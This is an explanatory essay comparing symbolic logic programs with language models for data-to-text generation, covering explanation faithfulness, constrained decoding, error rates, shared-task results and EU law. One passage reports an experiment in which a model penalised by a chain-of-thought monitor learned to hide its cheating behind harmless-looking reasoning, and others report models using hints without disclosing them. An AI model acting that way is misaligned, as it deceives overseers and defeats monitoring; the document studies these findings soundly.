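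Hint tests give similar results when the model has to work to use the hint. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports that 11 models often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but rarely did so when using the hint required a calculation. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, by Chen and colleagues, reports that models mentioned hints less often on difficult questions than on easier ones, with a relative drop of 44 per cent for Claude and 32 per cent for R1. This seems to conflict with the first result, but these hints gave away the answer, so the models could use them without reasoning, however hard the question was.

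If this is right, a model's explanations of its simple descriptions are especially doubtful. A current model can write, without intermediate steps, that student numbers rose from 87 to 125, so any reasoning it writes first may have little to do with its choice of "rose" over "soared".

### Training models to explain themselves

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried to teach models to name the true cause of their answers. For a sentence such as "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, they hid one word at a time and measured how far the probability of "negative" fell. They then trained the model to name the word with the largest effect. They tested it on new sentences by hiding the word it named and checking whether its classification changed.

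In a model with 13 billion weights, this happened for 14 per cent of the explanations before training and 25.5 per cent after, so about three quarters of the named words still failed the test. The gains often carried over to other kinds of explanation, such as rewriting the sentence so that its classification changes. The training examples came from nearly the same measurement as the test, so some improvement was to be expected. The models were based on Llama 2, released in 2023.

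Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a general form of this idea in *Position*. During training, a model would describe its own behaviour, for example by stating that it would refuse one request but not another. The developers would then check the description against the model's behaviour and reward agreement. Barez and colleagues note that attempts to train models to reason faithfully, including *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), have had only partial success so far.

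Rewarding the wrong thing can make explanations worse. In an OpenAI experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, a model lost reward when a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. It learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and continued to cheat. Zaman and Srivastava see a related risk in rewarding models for mentioning planted hints, because the models might learn to report those hints without becoming more open about anything else.

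### The hint test on a logic program

Nobody seems to have run a hint test on a logic program, but its result is easy to work out. Here is a shorter version of the bank's program, for a customer with an unsettled missed payment:

```
approved :- application, not flagged.
flagged  :- missed_payment, not settled.

application.   missed_payment.
```

The program derives `flagged`, so it does not approve the application. If someone adds the hint `suggested(approve).`, the answer set gains that one fact and nothing else changes. An engine can use a fact only where a rule has it as a condition, and no rule here has `suggested` as a condition, which anyone can confirm by searching the program for the word. We have no such guarantee for a language model, because attention can pass information from any token in the prompt to any later one.

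For the hint to work, someone has to write a rule that reads it:

```
approved :- application, suggested(approve).
```

The program now approves the application, and this rule must appear in the trace because no other rule can produce `approved`. A program with such a rule may be badly designed, but its trace shows the kind of influence that the models Chen and colleagues tested usually left out of their explanations.

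The record has to be complete, however. If the fact `settled.` replaces the extra rule and the suggestion, it blocks the flag, and the program approves the application. As in the earlier example, s(CASP) would cite the settled payment, but xclingo would cite only the application. By the standard of the hint test, xclingo's explanation would be unfaithful, although every line in it is true. Zaman and Srivastava want to distinguish this kind of omission from a false account.

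A correct proof can also fail the test of causal relevance. In the eye-treatment program, s(CASP) gave only Peter's lack of money as the reason against laser surgery, but the choice of corrective lenses would have ruled it out anyway. By Barez and colleagues' criterion, the stated reason would be irrelevant even though the proof used it. Their example of the square root of 144 may be similar. If a model gives the same answer after a step is removed, it may not have used the step, or it may have had another way to reach that answer.

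The trace also omits influences outside the program. If an employee entered `settled.` because a manager asked for a favour, s(CASP)'s trace would correctly show that the program relied on this fact, but it would not show the manager's request.

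## How closely can each kind of system be controlled?

Someone who understands why a program wrote a text may still want it to write a different one. A hospital that uses a program to summarise babies' heart rates needs four kinds of control. It has to control the content, so that every dangerous dip appears in the summary, and the form, such as the order of the sections. When a summary contains an error, an engineer has to be able to correct it without causing others. The program should also produce the same summary from the same data, in case someone later has to check what a doctor read.

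### Settings, rules and constraints

The simplest way to control a symbolic system is to change a parameter, such as verbosity in Data2Concept. Parameters only offer choices that a developer foresaw. Concept2Text, for example, has a parameter for language but none for style. Bertini and colleagues suggest labelling each alternative wording by verbosity and style, so that the program could match a user's preferences instead of choosing at random.

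For anything else, a person edits a rule or adds a constraint. In ASP, a constraint is a rule with nothing in front of the `:-`. It derives no facts, but it eliminates every answer set in which its conditions hold. Suppose a program has to choose which episodes of a heart-rate recording to report:

```
mentioned(E) :- episode(E), not left_out(E).
left_out(E)  :- episode(E), not mentioned(E).

:- dangerous(E), left_out(E).

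episode(a).    episode(b).    episode(c).
dangerous(a).  dangerous(b).
```

`E` stands for any episode. The first two rules let the program mention or leave out each of the three episodes, which gives eight answer sets. The constraint removes the six that leave out `a` or `b`. Even if someone adds rules later, no answer set can leave out an episode that the program classes as dangerous.

If an editor now adds a constraint that a summary may mention only one episode, the solver reports that no answer set exists, and the editor learns that the two demands conflict. But the guarantee covers only the selection, so a faulty rule in a later stage could still attach the wrong time to the dip, just as Concept2Text attached the wrong year to the growth in student numbers.

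### Repairs that spread

Changing the rules to fix one error can cause others. Suppose the bank's program flags customers who have missed a payment, and the bank wants to spare those who have agreed to a payment plan. An engineer adds `settled :- payment_plan.`, and the flags disappear. But if another rule closes the file of anyone who has settled, the bank now closes the files of people who still owe it money. The engineer could have found that rule by searching for `settled`, and avoided the problem by adding `not payment_plan` to the flagging rule instead. The engineer can also run the old and new versions on past cases and list every result that differs, although this only finds problems that occur in those cases.

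Rules can also form the endless cycles described earlier. Simonazzi and Dal Palù show part of a comparison rule with three alternative outputs. Two contain a marker whose name begins with "stop", apparently to keep the rule from firing on its own result. The third, which turns "A is greater than B" into "B is less than A", has no such marker, so the rule could fire on it again. Concept2Text avoids the alternative it chose last, so a second firing should pick an output with a marker and end the loop. If so, the rule terminates only because of how the program makes random choices, and someone could change that part without considering its effect on comparisons.

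### Prompts and fine-tuning

Users control a language model mainly through the prompt, which can contain instructions and a few examples of the desired output. Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on specific tasks and data (Karanikolas, Manga and colleagues, 2025, *Strengths and Weaknesses of LLM-Based and Rule-Based NLP Technologies*). Fine-tuning can have a large effect. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of research on instruction-following, cites an experiment in which people preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

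*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that both methods only change the probabilities of tokens. If fine-tuning raises the chance of a required word from 0.90 to 0.99, the model will still leave it out one time in a hundred.

Current models nearly always follow a single instruction but follow a smaller share of instructions when given many. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) combined up to twenty instructions, such as "use the word 'therefore'" or "write at most 50 words", and used programs to check the answers. The table gives the share of instructions that each model followed when asked for advice.

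| Instructions in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 95.9% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.5% |
| 16 | 62.1% | 53.5% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 60.4% | 43.3% | 20.0% |

The bottom row exaggerates the models' failings. Anand and Chattaraj drew the instructions at random from a pool of 22 without removing contradictions. About 82 per cent of random sets of twenty contain both "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words", and no model could have followed every instruction in those sets. But the models gave no warning. In one case with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini wrote JSON, a standard format for structured data, as instructed, which broke four other instructions. An ASP solver given incompatible constraints would have found no solution.

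Language models can also fail to follow many instructions at once, even when the instructions are compatible. Kutomanov describes a 2025 test in which 20 models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. When given all 500 words, the best model included 68 per cent of them. In a 2026 test of five models, almost no answer followed all 80 rules. Even a model that followed each rule 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 80 in only about 1.7 per cent of its answers (0.95^80).

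### Masking forbidden tokens

Constrained decoding controls the form of a text more strictly. Before the model chooses a token, a separate program, the checker, works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output and blocks all others. If $A$ is the set of permitted tokens and $z_v$ the score of token $v$, the probabilities at a temperature of 1 become

$$q_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w \in A} e^{z_w}} \text{ for } v \in A, \qquad q_v = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

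In an example from Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, a model has to write a JSON object with a city, a number of days and a temperature unit. The grammar requires the unit to be `"C"` or `"F"`, with quotation marks. Without the checker, the model wrote a bare `C`, which other software would reject. Suppose it has written `{"city":"Paris","days":3,"unit":` and that only three tokens have any real chance of coming next:

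| Next token | Score | Probability without the mask | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `C` | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| `"C"` | 1 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| `"F"` | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

Since the checker never permits a token that leads to a dead end, every finished output fits the grammar. But if the user had asked for Fahrenheit, the mask would triple the probability of both the right answer, `"F"`, and the wrong one, `"C"`. The grammar also accepts any text as the city and any number of days, so `{"city":"Rome","days":40,"unit":"C"}` is valid.

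A developer could put the data into the grammar, for instance by permitting only `"Paris"` as the city. That would guarantee the city, but only because the developer's program had already chosen it. For the sentence "The heart rate fell to 58", the grammar would have to fix the number and exclude "rose" and every other false verb. The more content a grammar guarantees, the more it resembles the handwritten rules of a symbolic system.

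Even the guarantee of form depends on a correct checker. Tokens do not line up with the units of a grammar. One token may contain the whole of `true`, only `tru`, or the two brackets `}]`. Testing tens of thousands of tokens from scratch at every step would take seconds, so checkers use shortcuts, and some earlier ones let through invalid outputs or blocked valid ones. Bhat and colleagues proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that their checker permits exactly the right tokens. In the process, they found and corrected a flaw in the published design that could let a text end in the middle of a unit. The proof assumes that extra whitespace never changes the meaning, which may not hold for languages such as Python.

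The output must also be complete, but a model with a token limit can run out halfway through a valid object. One remedy, described in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026), is to stop the model early and append an ending that a program has already verified.

Researchers disagree about whether masking harms the content. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues prove that it cannot lower the probability of the correct answer if the grammar permits that answer and the prompt, expected format and preceding reasoning stay the same. This is because each mask divides a permitted token's probability by the total for all permitted tokens, which is at most 1. In their tests on open models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding under these conditions. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026),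 by contrast, a model's accuracy fell from 50 to 38 per cent, a marginally significant difference (p = 0.059). Nguyen and colleagues attribute most such losses to differences in prompt and format.

Their proof does not cover constraints on the reasoning, and masking can push a model into answers it would rarely have given. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's answers begin with one token and 40 per cent with another. Only one in a hundred answers of the first type fits the grammar, but all of the second type do. About 1.5 per cent of the valid answers therefore begin with the first token. Masking raises that share to 60 per cent, because the checker permits both tokens at the start and then forces a valid ending.

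### Staying within the data

For comparison, Bertini and colleagues asked free chatbots available at the time, including ChatGPT 3.5 and Gemini, for ten versions of a sentence that had to preserve the exact meaning of their call-for-papers concept. The answers were generally accurate, but some left out attributes and some used verbs that did not quite fit. The researchers also found it difficult to enforce complete adherence through the prompt. They give no error counts, and they regard these faults as secondary because the chatbots do not meet their main requirement, explainability. The comparison gives examples of these errors but cannot show how common they are, especially in current models.

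*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) evaluates models that turn small sets of facts into text. Language models acting as judges found faithfulness errors in 2 to 10 per cent of the outputs of four prompted models and in 12 to 23 per cent of those of two fine-tuned ones. The researchers also checked 110 outputs of Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra by hand. Nine contained plausible additions that the data did not support, and one left out a fact. The older, fine-tuned T5-large had faithfulness errors in 14 of its 110 outputs and omissions in 11.

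The automatic judges caught only one of the twelve unsupported additions that people found in the two models' texts. The low error rates measured by these judges for prompted models are therefore probably underestimates, since additions were the only faithfulness error in Nemotron's checked texts. No input had more than seven facts, and Priyanka and colleagues expect more errors in longer reports.

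*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models in four languages, with both true and invented facts. With Kimi K3 as judge, the two largest models hallucinated in 0.6 to 0.7 per cent of their outputs and omitted facts in 0.3 to 0.5 per cent. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as judge, the hallucination rate for the same texts was 3 to 11 per cent. Kimi agreed better with human annotators, so its figures are more credible, but the choice of judge changed the hallucination rate by a factor of at least five.

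Some errors came from what a model had learned in training. When the data gave 2013 as the year of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year, although it was told to preserve every value. Kochelka and colleagues then tried a prompt that told the models to treat all the data as authoritative. The average faithfulness score changed by only 0.012 on a scale from 1 to 5, but more than half of the texts changed. An engineer who edits a rule can look up which other rules depend on it, but there is no such list for a sentence in a prompt.

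Rule-based systems can also omit facts. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), six experts examined 100 texts from each of several systems. A rule-based program, itself written by a language model, produced no hallucinations but omitted facts in 6 per cent of its texts. Prompted Llama 3.3 omitted facts equally often, and also had minor hallucinations, such as misspelt names, in 7 per cent of its texts and major ones in 5 per cent.

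### Can a low error rate replace a guarantee?

At least for form, strong models now make so few errors that a guarantee adds little. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 produced the requested format in 98.8 per cent of about 2,760 calls without strict enforcement. Software can detect the remaining 33 or so failures automatically and repeat the request.

Content errors are harder to detect because the output looks correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested models on extracting data from text, the reverse of data-to-text generation. GPT-5.4 produced the right format in over 99.9 per cent of cases, but only 82.5 per cent of the values matched the reference exactly. The scoring was strict, counting "USA" as wrong where the reference had "United States", and the researchers work for a company whose own model was in the test. Still, enforcing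 the format on three models changed the share of correct values by no more than 3.3 percentage points.

A symbolic system guarantees only that the text follows its rules, and the rules may be wrong or incomplete. Both kinds of system can therefore produce text with errors, and a good language model may do so less often. A hospital choosing between a symbolic system and a language model should test both.

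But even if a program makes no errors in 100 texts, its true error rate could still be about 3 per cent, because a program with that rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, someone would have to find no errors in about 30,000 texts. The constraint on dangerous episodes does not have to be tested this way because it holds for every input. A faulty rule fails in the same way whenever the same conditions recur, so one complaint can lead to a repair that fixes all such cases. A language model, by contrast, may add an unsupported detail to one report and leave it out of the next.

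A low error rate is probably good enough where readers have the data in front of them or a mistake would do little harm. A guarantee is needed where a particular omission must never happen, such as leaving a dangerous dip out of a summary that a doctor reads instead of the trace.

### Getting the same text again

With the probabilities from the earlier heart-rate example, two runs of random sampling would produce the same word only about 51 per cent of the time. Kochelka and colleagues asked each of nine models five times, at a temperature of 1, whether a set of facts was true, altered or fictional. The share of cases in which all five answers agreed ranged from 19 per cent for Tiny Aya to 98 per cent for Gemma 4 31B.

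A developer can remove the sampling by making the model always take the highest-scoring token. Small differences between runs can remain because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which may decide a near tie between tokens. When Kochelka and colleagues ran the same judging prompt twice with the same settings, 9 per cent of Kimi's scores and 11 per cent of DeepSeek's changed.

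Concept2Text also varies its wording on purpose. To repeat a sentence, a programmer would have to start the random number generator from the same value and restore the program's record of earlier choices, both of which are ordinary programming tasks. Data2Concept makes no random choice of content, but if two selections had exactly the same error, a new version of the solver might return a different one than the old version did.

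Upgrading a language model can slightly lower its accuracy on a particular task. Across all of Singh and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 got 78.3 per cent of values right, GPT-5 got 76.9 per cent and GPT-5.4 got 79.8 per cent. Prompts also do not carry over reliably between models. When Anand and Chattaraj reorganised their lists of instructions, GPT-5-mini followed 11 percentage points more of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no reliable change.

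Anyone who saves a copy of a model with published weights can keep using that version, but customers of a company's online service can use an old version only as long as the company offers it. When a new version of a rule-based program produces a different text, an engineer can compare the two versions line by line. Comparing the weights of two language models would produce billions of unlabelled differences.

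## What do rule-based systems give up in fluency, coverage and labour?

A hospital or bank that chooses a symbolic system for its guarantees may have to accept stiffer sentences, a narrower range of topics and months of extra work. Researchers have debated the trade-offs of transparency mostly for programs that make predictions, and their conclusions may not hold for programs that write.

### Three rules against 130 questions

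Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that an interpretable model is necessarily less accurate than a black box. Her main example is predicting whether people will be arrested again after their release. Many American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program that needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as this list:

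```
if       age 18 to 20 and male                  predict arrest
else if  age 21 to 23 and 2 to 3 prior offences predict arrest
else if  more than 3 prior offences             predict arrest
else                                            predict no arrest
```

A learning program, CORELS, found these rules in the data. It looks for the list that minimizes

$$\frac{\text{wrong predictions}}{\text{all predictions}} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

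CORELS applies a penalty, λ, for each rule in a list. If λ is 0.01, it adds a rule only if that lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. For the Broward County data, it found the best possible list in under a minute.

Rudin adds that long questionnaires introduce errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130). In her work on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The researchers gained much more by using the results to find and correct errors in the data.

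She therefore suggests a rule that nobody may use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. She accepts that some decisions might need a black box, but she had not come across one that did.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. One part of data-to-text generation, deciding what to report, is similar. For example, whether to report a dip in a baby's heart rate is a yes-or-no question that depends on a few measurements, such as the dip's depth and duration. A short list of rules might well answer it as accurately as a neural network.

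CORELS can count its errors because each person either was or was not arrested again, but a sentence has no single correct wording. The usual substitute is a score such as BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with texts people wrote from the same data. *The 2020 Bilingual, Bi-Directional WebNLG+ Shared Task* (Castro Ferreira, Gardent and colleagues, 2020) compared such scores with human ratings. BLEU had a correlation of only 0.38 with fluency and 0.27 with how completely a text covered its data, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A program that searched for the rules with the best BLEU score would therefore often choose the worse sentence. Good wording also depends on countless habits of usage, such as saying "a steep drop" but not "a high drop" in English, and no short list of rules contains them all.

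### Reliability without readable workings

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century without knowing how it worked. Some writers on medical ethics conclude that tested evidence of a system's accuracy matters more than an explanation of how it works. *“Just” accuracy?* summarizes their argument that physicians often cannot say why a treatment works, and patients are no worse off for it. A convincing theory can even do harm. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, a hospital should use whichever program makes the fewest mistakes in a proper trial, even if nobody understands how it works.

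*Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that people usually want interpretability for some further purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve it. This argument is strong for text generation, because a person or another program can check that a summary matches its data without knowing how the system produced it.

Such a comparison doesn't help someone who wants to know why a bank refused a loan, because a perfectly accurate letter may still leave out the reason. *“Just” accuracy?* itself argues that procedural fairness requires explanations when AI helps to allocate medical resources. The case for reliability also depends on being able to measure it, which takes very large tests when the errors that matter are rare.

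Rudin's proposed rule applies only where the interpretable model performs as well as the alternative. For text generation, the best evidence on how systems compare comes from shared tasks, in which several teams build systems for the same problem and people rate the output.

### How readers rated the texts

In the WebNLG tasks, programs describe small sets of facts such as "Barack Obama, birth year, 1961". In 2017 raters gave the rule-based system FORGe high scores on every criterion, for both familiar and unfamiliar topics, so the organisers used it as a baseline in 2020. That year, people rated 178 English texts from each system on scales from 0 to 100. The table shows ratings for topics that were in the training data and for new ones, such as films.

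| System | Correctness, familiar | Correctness, new | Fluency, familiar | Fluency, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written texts | 93 | 94 | 88 | 91 |
| Amazon AI (neural) | 94 | 93 | 88 | 91 |
| ORANGE-NLG (neural) | 91 | 66 | 85 | 70 |
| FORGe (rules) | 94 | 90 | 83 | 82 |
| RALI (rules) | 91 | 92 | 79 | 75 |

Using rules caused little or no loss of accuracy. Across all topics, the rule-based systems FORGe and RALI were in the same top group as the human-written texts for covering the data, adding nothing to it and stating the facts correctly. In fluency, they scored about 7 and 12 points below the human texts, while the best neural systems matched the human texts. Neural systems differed most from one another on new topics, where ORANGE-NLG lost a quarter of its correctness score and Amazon's system lost almost nothing.

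FORGe's developers had written a basic template for every property missing from the training data, while the neural networks had to handle the new topics without such help. The ratings are also somewhat noisy. Castro Ferreira and colleagues identified 21 careless raters who had supplied about a quarter of the English judgements, and they replaced most of those judgements and deleted the rest.

Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, report a similar test with later models. To stop systems from relying on memorised facts, the organisers gave each set of facts in three versions: true, with swapped names ("Lady Gaga, birth year, 1961"), and invented. People rated the texts from 1 to 7. In each cell below, the first figure is for facts from DBpedia, the familiar source, and the second is for newly collected facts from Wikidata.

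| System | No omissions | No additions | Grammar | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDFpyrealb (rules alone) | 5.72 / 5.42 | 5.47 / 5.00 | 4.69 / 4.18 | 4.81 / 4.39 |
| SaarLST (rules and Mixtral-8x7B) | 5.75 / 6.03 | 5.50 / 5.81 | 5.96 / 6.12 | 5.89 / 6.06 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN (fine-tuned Mistral-7B) | 5.44 / 5.42 | 5.38 / 5.24 | 5.88 / 5.71 | 5.82 / 5.67 |
| OSU CompLing (fine-tuned Llama 2) | 4.77 / 4.69 | 4.64 / 4.49 | 5.21 / 5.09 | 5.29 / 5.16 |

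On familiar facts, the rule-based system RDFpyrealb shared first place for avoiding omissions but came last for grammar and fluency. On new facts, its scores fell on all four criteria, and SaarLST, which combines rules with a language model, led on each. RDFpyrealb still did better on content than OSU CompLing, a language model that omitted and added more information in both settings.

A score of only 5.00 for avoiding additions is odd for a program without a neural network. A template may have misstated a relation that its author had not foreseen, or raters may have marked clumsy sentences down on every criterion. Sedoc and colleagues also had four language models rate the same texts, and the models gave RDFpyrealb 6.65 for avoiding additions on the new facts. This fits the second explanation but does not prove it.

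The language models in this test are now several generations old. Newer ones write better and add few unsupported facts when the input is this short. Rule-based systems have probably not closed the gap in fluency since 2024, and their accuracy lead over the weaker models in the test is no longer a good guide to how they would compare with current models.

### Why rules take so long to write

FORGe has about 2,000 rules, most of which work for any topic. But for WebNLG, its developers had to add knowledge of each property by hand. For "birth year", for example, they wrote a template that links a person to a year, entered the necessary words in a dictionary along with the constructions they occur in, and added every inflected form. The English training data contained 372 properties, and the test data added 39 more. RALI needed 200 handwritten sentence templates for the same task.

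Each condition added to a rule multiplies the cases its author has to provide for. If a sentence compares a shop's sales with last year's (higher, lower or equal) and with the forecast (above, below or on target), there are nine cases. A third comparison of the same kind makes 27. Some of these need a different sentence, because "sales rose but missed the forecast" has a contrast that "sales rose and beat the forecast" lacks. The author has to anticipate all this before seeing the data, and also write several versions of every sentence so that a thousand reports don't sound identical.

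A program can extract templates from examples instead, which saves labour. The Vietnamese team DANGNT-SGU did this for WebNLG in 2020 by replacing names in the training texts with placeholders. Raters scored its texts level with human ones for coverage of the data but 11 points lower for fluency.

The labour is worthwhile only if the program writes many texts. Dale (2023) reports in *Navigating the text generation revolution* that the smallest customers of Textual.ai, which sells software for product descriptions, produced about 1,000 texts a year and the largest 800,000. If setting up the templates took 40 hours, that would be 2.4 minutes per text over one year for the smallest customers and less than a fifth of a second for the largest. Very few of the customers wrote the templates themselves.

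Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more expertise and computing time, but argues that this is better than using a flawed model when the stakes are high. Her argument is convincing for a neonatal ward that needs one kind of report for years, but much weaker for a shop that adds new kinds of product every month. Language models can now write many of the rules, which reduces the work for both.

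### What companies did when language models arrived

About a dozen companies selling rule-based text generation started up between 2007 and 2016. Most of their products were simpler than Concept2Text. A customer wrote templates that mixed fixed text with variables and conditions, and the software filled in the data and handled details such as plural endings.

Dale interviewed ten of these companies in May and June 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT. None ignored language models, and nearly all had begun to build them into their products. They told customers that the models were good for creative writing but might hallucinate, whereas their own software would not. Dale calls this reliability their "moat".

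Most of the features the companies added used a language model to help people write templates, for example by suggesting alternative wordings. A person can check a suggestion once before the template produces thousands of texts from it, whereas if a language model writes part of every text, someone has to check each one. Narrativa, Retresco and Textual.ai allowed customers to use language models in this second way and to decide how much to check. The German company 2TXT went further with an experimental product that generated whole descriptions directly from product data, but hallucinations in German were so common that the cost of checking made the product uneconomic. Yseop, which serves the pharmaceutical industry, could take more risks because its customers produce clinical study reports one at a time and review each one anyway. It still limited its language models to revising human-written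 text, for instance by summarizing it or changing its tense.

Dale did not expect the companies' competitive advantage to last much longer, and thought customers might soon ask a language model for a report instead of using a template. Dale had been chief technology officer of Arria, one of the ten companies, and still held shares in it. The interviews predate the drop in language models' error rates since 2023. That drop has weakened the companies' main selling point wherever a rare mistake is tolerable.

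### Does European law favour symbolic systems?

Bertini and colleagues write that the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems to be sufficiently transparent and explainable and to provide evidence for their outputs. They see an opportunity for logic programming because deep neural networks have difficulty meeting these requirements. Similar claims are common in research on symbolic systems, but the Act requires less than they suggest.

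Article 13 applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain the output.

Article 86 lets people demand a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. A loan applicant therefore has a right to learn why the bank refused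 the loan, but not why the letter says "refused" instead of "could not approve". Bertini and colleagues' example, an automatic description of an electrocardiogram, would normally be high-risk because it belongs to a medical device, but Article 86 does not cover medical devices.

Neither article requires a system to be interpretable by design or rules out a post hoc explanation. A bank could score applicants with a neural network and use a separate method to identify the main grounds for a refusal. Rudin noticed a similar gap in the EU's data protection law, where it was unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly closed that gap in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian customer who was denied a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that data protection law required the company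 to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough.

If courts read Article 86 in the same way, neither a plausible but unfaithful explanation nor an unedited rule trace would satisfy it. A bank with a symbolic system would still find it easier to prove that the reasons in its letter were the real ones.

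Some of the simplest rule-based programs may be exempt from these duties. According to the Act's preamble, the term "AI system" should not cover programs that only carry out operations automatically under rules defined solely by people. This probably excludes a basic mail-merge template but not a logic program, because the preamble counts approaches that infer from encoded knowledge as AI.

Under the original Act, both articles would apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay the section that contains Article 13, until December 2027 at the latest for those uses and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The proposal did not delay the chapter that contains Article 86, but that article depends on the definition of "high-risk", which is in the part the Commission wanted to postpone. The original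 date stands unless the Parliament and the Council approved the change in time, which a bank can confirm in the current text of Article 113.

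## What happens when a language model rewords a symbolic system's output?

In the 2024 shared task, the system with the best ratings on new facts combined rules with a language model. In the simplest combination, a symbolic or statistical method determines the content and a language model supplies only the wording. The result should be fluent text that still rests on rules, provided the model does not change the content.

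### From a decision to a paragraph

Such a system works in up to four steps.

1. A program extracts whatever determined the result: a rule, a proof or a list of influential factors.
2. It puts this into a prompt, with background such as the meaning of field names.
3. The language model writes the text.
4. A program or a person checks the text against the extracted material.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, used the first three steps to explain the behaviour of simulated rescue robots, treating the control program as a black box. They trained a decision tree to imitate the robots. For any situation, the path through the tree gives a list of conditions, which templates turn into sentences for the prompt. The researchers then tested situations in which two strategies would lead to the same move. For robots that explored every room before clearing rubble, the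 explanation identified the right strategy in 18 of 20 cases. When the prompt contained samples of past behaviour instead of the path, the explanation was never right, because the model tended to assume that a robot would go straight for the rubble.

The tree only imitates the robots, so a text can match the tree and still misdescribe the robots. A logic program avoids this problem because its rule trace is exact. A text based on that trace can be unfaithful only if the rewording distorts it or the system misinterpreted the question.

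*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning assistant that uses language models to translate between a user and a planner. A parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but the evening is too short for both the match and the cooking. The planner computes the smallest sets of goals that the parent would have to drop. When the parent asks how to find time to cook, a language model translates the question into a formal one, the planner identifies the match as the goal to drop, and a language model tells the parent they would have to cancel it. If the first translation is wrong, the parent gets a correct answer to a different question.

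### Putting mined rules into words

In *Rule2Text*, Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li (2025) reworded rules that a program called AMIE had found in knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "Anna, mother of, Tom". One such rule is that the husband of a child's mother is probably the child's father. This rule has three atoms, each a relation between two things, and AMIE looked for rules with up to three atoms. It kept a rule if the graph confirmed the rule's conclusion in at least a tenth of the cases that met its conditions, and if the rule covered at least a tenth of the known facts of the type it predicted.

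Three trained annotators scored explanations of 100 rules for correctness and clarity on a scale of 1 to 5. Correctness meant that the explanation contained every part of the rule in the right logical relation, and clarity meant that it was easy to read.

| Model and prompt | Correctness | Clarity | Correctness, two atoms | Correctness, three atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, basic prompt | 3.94 | 4.12 | 4.22 | 3.78 |
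| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with types | 4.21 | 4.19 | 4.25 | 4.18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with types and chain of thought | 4.28 | 4.26 | 4.38 | 4.22 |
| GPT-4o mini, with types and chain of thought | 4.45 | 4.53 | 4.52 | 4.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with types and chain of thought | 4.67 | 4.70 | 4.80 | 4.61 |

The "types" given to the model specify what each variable stands for, such as a sports championship rather than any event. They helped most with the longer rules. In an earlier test, adding two sample explanations to the prompt made no difference.

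Three-atom rules scored lower in every row, as did rules with long relation names that the graph's makers had joined from two shorter ones. The basic prompt averaged only 3.63 on rules with these joined names. These models are now several generations old, and current ones would probably score higher. But a three-atom rule is much shorter than a trace from Concept2Text or a proof from s(CASP).

With the basic prompt, the explanations averaged 0.22 entities that were not in the rule, or about one for every five explanations. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li consider this negligible, and they stopped counting such additions when they compared the three models. Gemini made another error when it had to work out the types itself from three examples of each rule. For one rule about athletes in general, all three examples came from tennis, so Gemini took the rule to be about tennis players.

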